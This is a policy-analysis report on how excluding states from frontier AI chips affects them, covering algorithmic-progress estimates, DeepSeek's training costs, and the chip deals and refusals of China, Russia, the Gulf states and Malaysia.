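Defence is more demanding, because a government that wants to find the flaws in its own networks before a rival does has to search a great deal of software with a model at least as good as the rival's. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair flaws before others can exploit them. A state without that access is exposed during those months. K3 failed to take full control in any of the 41 Chrome tests, which suggests that the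 exposure was real in mid-2026, though the tests had no active defenders and provide little evidence about well-protected military systems.

There is much less evidence on other military uses, because armed forces rarely disclose how much compute they have. A drone that recognises targets runs a small model on a chip it carries, so a shortage of data centre chips hardly affects it once the model exists. Sorting satellite images and intercepted messages takes more compute, but 1% of the compute in ChinaTalk's count would be 28,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese government could reserve that much for its armed forces with little effect on the rest of the economy, and the shortage would mostly affect companies. A strategic loss is more likely to come from worse models than from too few chips to run them, unless military planning comes to depend on very large numbers of AI agents.

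### Russia

Russia lost access to advanced chips in 2022, when the United States and its allies imposed sanctions after it invaded Ukraine. It has no domestic substitute comparable to Huawei's chips. Russian processor designers had relied on TSMC, which stopped making their chips. Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, had built three supercomputers with Nvidia A100s by late 2021. The largest had about 1,600 of these chips, equivalent to roughly 500 H100s. Under the November 2026 rule, a single Chinese customer may rent more than that abroad without a licence.

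Russian companies have nevertheless kept developing language models. Yandex still releases its own, and in November 2025 the state-controlled bank Sberbank published the weights of a model with about 700 billion parameters, built on a design similar to DeepSeek's. AISI and CAISI have compared American models only with Chinese or open ones, and their published results include no estimate of how far Russia lags.

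Even a measured lag between Russian and American AI would be hard to attribute to the loss of chips. The war takes money and engineers that might have gone into AI, and wider sanctions cut Russian companies off from foreign capital, software and cloud services. Russia's digital minister told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad and not returned. Russian AI was also well behind before 2022, so part of any gap today would predate the loss of chips.

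Russia can download Chinese models and run them on whatever chips it has. Unlike China's, its loss from being cut off from frontier chips therefore depends partly on whether Chinese companies keep releasing their best models. If China joined a coalition that restricted open weights, Russia and other excluded states without a chip industry would lose more by staying out.

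## Does algorithmic progress shrink the loss?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good AI models with less computing power. A state without frontier chips can use these methods too, so lacking the chips may matter less each year if the state only wants AI of a certain quality. But its rivals also benefit, so the loss may not shrink if the state wants to keep up with the leader.

### How fast efficiency improves

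Researchers combine methods and hardware in one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it in essence as

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

If new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds, 10,000 chips can do what used to take 30,000. Algorithmic efficiency here includes better training data, which may account for much of the improvement.

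*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

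Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

C = k × ln F + b

To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the methods were the same and only the compute differed, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

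exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is as wide as 1 to 50 mainly because k is estimated from only twelve models. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone would give an estimated gain of about 20 times a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers repeat a result that someone else has already achieved. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. That amount falls by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of 57, which MIRI rounds to 60. The paper gives a best guess of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

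These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's includes the gains from distillation, while Ho and Denain's team left out models known to be distilled. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute already spent on the original. But distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the model being copied.

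Noise also explains part of the difference. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists gains for individual scores that range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. One of these trends starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, but AI methods had not improved that much in a week. After a reader objected that Grok 3 and one Llama model drove the results, the author removed both. The weighted average fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the better guide.

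Newer models also reason for longer before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, a model seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model needed many more tokens for each answer and cost more to run.

Epoch AI's author guesses that the overall gain, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

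### Reaching a level and keeping up with a leader

Suppose a state has a tenth of the leader's compute and its supply never grows. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, it reaches the leader's present level when r^t = 10, which takes

t = ln 10 / ln r

| Estimate | Yearly gain (r) | Years to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 |
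| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 |

The state catches up sooner if it also gets more chips. If its physical compute grows by a factor of g each year, it makes up a tenfold shortfall in ln 10 / ln(r × g) years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. If the state's compute grew that fast, it would make up the shortfall in 11 months even with the lowest algorithmic gain in the table.

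This makes the observed lag of Chinese models hard to interpret. The rough rule that each fourfold difference in compute adds six and a half months to the lag corresponds to an r × g of about 13. That value is consistent with methods improving threefold a year while compute grows about fourfold, but also with methods improving thirteenfold a year with no new chips.

However, the leader also benefits from algorithmic progress. If both sides use the same methods, the leader's effective compute after t years is r^t × C and the follower's is r^t × C/10, so the ratio stays at ten whatever the value of r. The follower eventually reaches each level of effective compute, but always later than the leader.

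By Ho and Denain's figures, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. Leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, so a state with a tenth of the compute would reach the same capability about eight months later. A state whose supply of chips stopped growing would gain only about 0.3 units a year, from better methods, and would fall a further five or six months behind each year.

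*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of algorithmic progress. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can do more with the same budget, so those with the most compute go further. Training a model to classify 93% of a standard set of images correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had become cheaper. By 2021 a student could afford to train such a model, and a company that still spent $1,000 could aim for a better one.

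In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending is constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. But when a developer releases its model's parameters, everyone else gains that model's capabilities at once.

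If the leader keeps its algorithmic advances secret, a follower can fall further behind even as its own effective compute grows. If the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's threefold, a tenfold gap in effective compute becomes twentyfold after a year and fortyfold after two. The follower still reaches the leader's original level in 2.1 years.

### When a gap in compute stops mattering

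Even a constant tenfold gap in compute matters less if extra performance eventually has no use. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute gains almost nothing on that task.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both sides' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the gap between them always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate, which can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last forever.

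Both measures can describe the same models. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model fails it by getting any step wrong. The leader's model gets 0.1% of steps wrong and the follower's gets 1% wrong, and better methods later cut both error rates by 90%.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, at first | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |
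| Steps completed half the time, at first | 693 | 69 | 624 |
| Steps completed half the time, later | 6,931 | 693 | 6,238 |

The follower's disadvantage would eventually matter little to a company that only needs ten-step tasks, but it would remain just as serious for one that wants to automate whole research projects.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls only delay the restricted state if extra performance stops being useful beyond some level, but can preserve a lasting gap if it doesn't. However, if a contract or a battle goes to whichever side has the better system, even a tiny advantage can bring the whole reward.

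A limit may also take a long time to have any effect. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. By the paper's formula, the leader's advantage in predicting text widens for about three years, then shrinks even though its spending keeps growing. With an older estimate of how performance improves with compute, the peak comes after about ten years. The researchers are also unsure whether the result applies to models that learn by trial and error, because these can go beyond imitating human text.

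### Whether large developers gain more

The calculations so far treat a new method as equally useful to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and their colleagues tested this assumption by training small models with methods from different years. They compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models until about 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested helped equally at every size.

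They then extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023. At that scale, efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since 2012, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which both help large developers more, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer who used only 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency had risen perhaps 20-fold, or by a factor of 1.3 a year.

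If algorithms become 2.1 times as efficient each year, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.1 years to reach the leader's present level. If they become only 1.3 times as efficient each year, it needs more than eight years. The slower rate hardly applies to China, where Moonshot used several hundred million times as much compute to train Kimi K2.5. It matters more for a small state with few chips and no leading developer.

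The evidence for this is thin. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation reaches more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in data or later stages of training, which may help small developers just as much.

A lack of chips can slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need experiments to develop and check new ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. An excluded state can avoid repeating this work as long as others publish their results. If they stop, it has to rediscover the methods with fewer chips.

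### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models are the best-known evidence that better methods can replace chips. The company released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any company.

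Many accounts, including *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), report that R1 cost less than $6 million to train. That figure is almost certainly for V3. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

This is only the price of the chip time used to train V3. It excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek stated in its V3 report. It also excludes salaries and the later training that produced R1. Other Chinese developers use far more compute on experiments than on final training, so the full cost of developing V3 was probably several times higher. Some critics also doubt the reported number of chip hours.

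The size of the improvement depends on which model V3 is compared with. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before V3, was no better and took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many hours as V3. An 11-fold gain every five months would compound to about 300-fold in a year, far above any of the main estimates. More likely, Meta used an unusually large amount of compute for the quality it achieved.

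Compared with GPT-4, V3 looks more ordinary and roughly continues an existing trend. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million and appeared 21 months before V3, which cost $5.6 million. That is about a fivefold fall per year, part of which came from cheaper hardware. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true improvement was faster, but the $100 million may include costs that DeepSeek left out of its figure.

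*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* argues that the export controls backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become efficient. To save computing or memory, V3 does much of its arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, uses only a few of its experts for each token and stores earlier text in compressed form. The paper also cites a RAND report that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to operate as comparable American ones. But American developers have good reason to save money too, and this evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek would have ignored such savings if it had had more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips.

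V3 is also weak evidence about strict controls, because the H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the banned H100. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes only that hardware controls can't completely stop a country from developing models close to the best. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show how much better DeepSeek's models would have been with more chips.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a follower can match a capability that another lab has already demonstrated. Epoch AI considers this unsurprising if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. Neither efficiency gains nor distillation would have helped DeepSeek get ahead of OpenAI.

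### Whether better methods make missing chips more valuable

Better algorithms let each chip do more useful work, so a state could lose more from each chip it is denied. This follows from the performance effect, but only under certain conditions.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and v the value of effective compute to the state. With C1 chips under free access and C0 without it, the exclusion cost is

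P = v(A × C1) − v(A × C0) − the price of the extra chips

Better methods raise A in both terms and don't directly change the price of the chips. Suppose unrestricted access would double the state's compute. The table shows how the value of the missing chips, before subtracting their price, changes as efficiency improves, with today's value set to 100 in each row.

| How value depends on effective compute x | Today | Methods 10 times better | Methods 100 times better |
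|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square root, √x | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| Each doubling adds the same amount, log x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Approaches a limit, x / (1 + x) | 100 | 26 | 3 |

Algorithmic progress makes the missing chips more valuable if a 1% increase in effective compute lowers the value of a further unit by less than 1%. This is likely when a country has much more work for AI than its chips can handle. Zhipu has had to turn away paying customers, so a method that let each chip serve twice as many customers would make an extra chip worth more to it. Companies might also order more chips once each one earned more, which would raise C1 and increase the loss further.

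Algorithmic progress shrinks the loss when the amount of work is fixed. A tax office that wants to check every return once needs fewer chips as algorithms improve, and eventually the chips it already has are enough.

Some improvements reduce the number of chips needed to train a model but increase the number needed to run it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though the models cost much more to run. Such a change makes it easier for a state without access to frontier chips to build a good model, but harder to offer that model to everyone.

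### A state that wants a level and a state that wants parity

Exclusion delays a state that wants to reach a fixed level of AI. If free access would multiply the state's compute by D, the delay is ln D / ln r years. For China's yearly chip supply, D is between 1.7 and 2.9, far below its compute gap with the United States.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Delay if D is 1.7 | Delay if D is 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
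| 2.1 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 2 months | 5 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 3 months |

These figures treat D as the change in China's total compute and assume its supply doesn't grow. If it did, the delays would be shorter.

Suppose the desired level is worth $100 billion a year to a state and the coalition's obligations cost it $5 billion a year. If r is 6 and D is 2.9, exclusion costs the state $59 billion once, so joining is worthwhile if the commitment lasts less than about 12 years, ignoring discounting. If r is 60 and D is 1.7, exclusion costs only $13 billion, and the limit falls to about 2.6 years. Whether such a state should join can therefore depend on the estimate of catch-up speed. If another country releases a good enough model for anyone to download, the state loses almost nothing by staying outside, provided it has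 enough chips to run the model.

The number of chips needed to run a given service falls too. MIRI's analysis cites an estimate that models become about three times as efficient to run each year, after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. At that rate, a state with half the chips it needs for a fixed amount of service would have enough in about eight months.

A state that wants parity with the leader faces a loss that recurs every year. Because better methods help both sides equally, r does not affect its calculation. If being further behind costs it $10 billion a year and the obligations cost $5 billion a year, joining leaves it better off over any period.

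But for exclusion to be a loss, access has to bring the state closer to parity. Free access to chips would close less than a fifth of China's yearly compute gap with the United States. A government that cared only about full equality would therefore lose nothing by being excluded, while one that valued each step closer would lose something every year.

Three findings would matter more to this second government than a better estimate of r. Its loss would grow if new methods helped large developers more than small ones, or if leaders kept their methods secret. It would shrink if improving the abilities the government cared about stopped being useful beyond some point. The evidence on whether new methods favor large developers comes from very small models, and whether improvement stops being useful depends on what the abilities are used for.

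China's government has reason to care about both the economic and the strategic loss. Many Chinese businesses only need models that are good enough for particular tasks, so algorithmic progress could quickly shrink the economic loss. The strategic loss could stay the same, because China's armed forces compare themselves with American ones.

If a state wants parity with the leader, chips alone might not satisfy it for long. Suppose again that the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the state's threefold, so the gap in effective compute doubles each year. Even if free access multiplied the state's compute by 2.9, after about a year and a half the state would be as far behind as it was before. To keep such a member, a coalition might have to share its methods as well as its chips.

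## Government decisions: what states have given up or refused for chips

The concessions a government makes to get chips set a lower limit on how much it values them. If it accepts inspections that cost it $2 billion a year, access must be worth at least that much to it, but it might have accepted inspections costing ten times as much. Economists call this way of inferring value revealed preference.

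A government may refuse chips because it thinks they are worth less than what it would have to give up, because it expects the supply to stop, or because it hopes for a better offer. Suppose imported chips bring $3 billion a year in benefits but do $5 billion of lasting damage to the country's own chip industry. The country then gains from importing them only if the supply lasts more than 20 months.

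### China's refusal of the H20

The United States barred sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In return for licences, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc yêu cầu trung tâm dữ liệu của Nhà nước*. By then Beijing no longer wanted the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, hidden features that could let outsiders track or disable a chip, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Chinese government told technology companies to stop buying H20s, and Nvidia halted production, according to Investor.bg's *Китай може би е на крачка от това да открие своята Nvidia*.

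In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China also told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc* reports that officials considered Chinese products just as good. It cites Howard Yu, a professor at a Swiss business school, who thinks Beijing had concluded that relying on American technology was riskier than developing its own.

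Rules for state-backed data centres went further. State-owned centres had to get at least half their chips from Chinese makers, VnEconomy reports. In November 2025, the government ordered new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Removing working chips is expensive, so this order is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than its warnings about backdoors.

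### China's handling of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. Beijing faced a harder choice this time, because no Chinese chip matched it. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million. In January 2026 Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, but the government approved a first batch later that month, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*. Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026) reports that the batch was over 400,000 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Officials also discussed making importers buy a quota of Chinese chips.

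By May, none of the H200s had arrived. Buyers had held back after new guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Reuters' sources said that changes on the American side had prompted the guidance, but did not specify the changes. The terms of sale were also a problem, because the US government takes 25% of the proceeds and the chips have to pass through American territory so that it can legally collect this share. Chinese officials were reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

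In July, Beijing relented a little and told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which also reported that the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

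The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James reports that each got about 10,000 chips and that China's state planning agency approves every purchase. Most of the H200s a company may buy under its American licence have to stay outside the mainland, so Beijing objects more to Chinese companies installing Nvidia chips at home than to their using them.

In early November, Reuters' sources said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Their combined computing power is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

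The figure of 600,000 may be too high. According to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200s and related chips to Chinese customers from late July to late October. At the previous year's price of about $37,500 a chip, that would buy 64,000 H200s. The rest of the stock could still belong to Nvidia, or the sources could be wrong.

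These prices allow a rough estimate of what China loses by keeping the chips out. If a legal importer would pay about $37,500, the premium is about $75,000 a chip. With linear demand, permanently excluding 600,000 chips would cost China about $22 billion, or 0.1% of one year's GDP. Excluding 64,000 would cost at most $5 billion. The loss would be smaller if the chips eventually got in, but that now also depends on Nvidia, which said on 17 November that it no longer ships them to China and gave no reason.

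### The 2027 budgets

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers in response to the US rule on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may move up to half its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, or most of it if access ends altogether.

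Half of 30 billion yuan would buy about 60,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at the September price, nearly a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese chipmakers already can't keep up with demand. Tencent may also give more business to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on chips of their own design.

The Straits Times' sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow and Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba has said it may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. These plans suggest that the companies expect a real loss, because they would spend the same money on domestic chips if those could easily replace Nvidia's. However, they have not decided how much to move and are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

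### Why Beijing refused

Beijing may have refused chips in 2025 because it thought it would lose little. Officials then rated Chinese chips as highly as the RTX Pro 6000D, and even Nvidia's best chips cost only slightly more on the black market than in the United States. That explanation doesn't fit 2026, when prices rose severalfold and limited approvals in July suggested that officials recognised a shortage of chips for training. China's Foreign Ministry also still objects to the American controls (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

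Beijing more likely accepts the loss in order to become self-sufficient. According to CNA, Beijing approved H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. It has also treated foreign components differently from finished foreign chips. Chinese firms were free to stockpile foreign memory because Huawei needs it for its own products, while H200s compete with those products.

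However, Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so allowing more H200 imports would take few orders from it now. Protecting Huawei makes more sense in the long term, because developers who keep using Nvidia's chips have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, and investors may hesitate to pay for new factories if imports could return.

Beijing may also see little value in chips if Washington can cut off the supply again. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within months, and its November rule threatens rentals that Chinese companies had reserved for years. Fear of a cut-off explains why China won't rely on Nvidia for the long term, but not why it would leave H200s in Hong Kong. Chips that have already arrived keep working after a new ban unless someone can disable them remotely, so a government that expected a ban and trusted the hardware would import as many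 as it could beforehand.

Suspicion of backdoors could explain that, because a backdoor would make even delivered chips dangerous. But the Chinese authorities don't apply this concern consistently. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two H200s in October and rented others from Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The two chips were for its management school, so the purchase doesn't prove that the armed forces trust them.

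Bargaining may also play a part, since a government that wants better chips or looser controls on chipmaking machines has reason to hide how much it needs the H200. In March 2026 the state-run Global Times ran a headline citing an analyst who said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional". Chinese companies evidently disagreed. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

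A mixture of self-sufficiency and distrust best fits the evidence on Beijing's motives. In the joining condition, Beijing seems to count dependence on American chips as a large part of K, the cost of membership. A coalition could not reduce K simply by offering more chips.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE had made large concessions by the time it received its first chips. Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025), which relays a CNBC report, says the UAE replaced Chinese-developed systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related holdings. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) adds that the UAE agreed to oversee the chips' security jointly with the United States and pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

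In November 2025, the United States licensed up to 35,000 chips for the UAE. When the first batch arrived in May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said of his country's choice of American technology, "we are not hedging" (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). In July, the US government stopped requiring licences for the UAE government and for approved companies, including G42, the country's main AI company (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). G42 can buy chips without a licence for at least nine months from that date.

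The UAE must have had reasons besides chips for its investment pledge, so it is hard to say what it gave up for chips alone. At $40,000 each, the 35,000 chips in the first licence cost $1.4 billion, a thousandth of the pledge. The UAE will own what it buys, but if the investments earned one percentage point less than they would elsewhere, it would forgo up to $14 billion a year, still far more than the chips cost.

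The July decision had other causes. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. The decision also made it easier for the UAE to buy American military equipment and satellites. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser who controls G42, had agreed with others to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

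The clearest concession for chips is G42's break with Chinese suppliers. Its main cost is the business G42 might have done with China, whose value is hard to estimate. Emirati officials have since indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners. If it does, the UAE will give up some control over its leading AI developer, though G42 may expect to gain customers and investors.

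### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In November 2025, Saudi Arabia raised its planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The same week, Washington licensed chips for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. The two governments did not disclose what safeguards the Saudi side had accepted. The amounts licensed for the Gulf states are much smaller than Humain's announced plans (Wilkins, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*).

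| State | Licensed by the United States | Announced plans | Reported arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35,000 chips in November 2025, no licence needed by approved buyers since July 2026 | 5-gigawatt data centre campus | First batch by May 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 chips in November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips in three years, some for use in the United States | First batch by the end of 2025 |
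| Qatar | 300,000 chips in November 2026 | Up to 200,000 for data centres owned by American companies | None |

أموال's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* describes the Saudi plan and reports Humain's first shipment of Nvidia chips, but doesn't give the shipment's size. Humain had Nvidia B300s and AMD chips in service by about September 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

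A state may also control only some of the chips on its territory. In October, Humain agreed with Nvidia on about 27,000 more chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). About 6,000 are B300s for Humain's own cloud service, with installation starting in late 2026. The other 21,000, due from mid-2027, still need a final agreement. An unnamed American customer would use five-sevenths of that capacity, leaving about 12,000 of the 27,000 chips for Humain's own service. Qatar's state AI company will receive only about a third of the chips in the Qatari deal.

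Hosting American companies brings income, but it gives a state less strategic advantage than running its own models. An estimate of what Gulf governments gain from access should therefore count the chips used by American companies separately from those the governments use to run their own models.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's concessions are about monitoring. Since July 2025, anyone sending American AI chips out of the country has needed a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 12 November 2026, a few days before the US announced its rule on remote access, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*). He later limited the requirement to GPUs under American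 export controls. The government expects to present the bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

The United States has not promised Malaysia a specific number of chips in return. Johari described the bargain as one between Washington and each data centre operator. An operator that follows the American rules "can buy the chip", he said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

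Malaysia mainly stands to lose business. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the American restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. Collecting data from operators costs the state little by comparison, but enforcing American rules against Chinese customers could cost much more, since industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

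Malaysia may not be able to do everything it has agreed to. On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of importers and told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Some operators only rent out space and power and may not know who uses the computers. Electricity use can reveal a suspicious mismatch with reported imports, but not how many chips a building contains.

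### The middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made many more governments decide whether to accept American conditions in return for more chips. It put most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia, in a middle tier between close American allies and states under an arms embargo. Each middle-tier country could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027 without special approval. Its government could have doubled this quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

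The US government announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, just before most of it would have applied, so no government had to decide whether to sign an agreement to get another 50,000 H100s. The Gulf states have since done at least as well by negotiating separately. Counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, the first Saudi licence was equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, nearly the doubled quota of 100,000. Malaysia has accepted more monitoring without securing any quota.

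### What a coalition could expect

These governments made concessions about whom they buy from, whom they serve and how they guard their chips, but none agreed to limit its own AI development. The UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted chips to build more AI, and the American terms allowed that. A coalition that restricted the training of new models would remove part of the chips' value to its members, so the Gulf deals aren't evidence that these states would accept such a restriction.

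They also had weaker alternatives than China, which has its own chip industry. Huawei has tried to sell AI chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews, but it can't meet demand at home. The UAE accepted an arrangement that guarantees G42 only nine months of free purchases, perhaps because it trusts the United States to renew it. China would probably want a much longer guarantee, because it would be joining a coalition led by its main rival.

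China's refusal of the H200 is equally limited evidence. Washington offered an older chip, in restricted numbers and on terms it could change at any time. Beijing might respond differently to a lasting supply of the newest chips, especially if a body it trusted tested them outside the United States.

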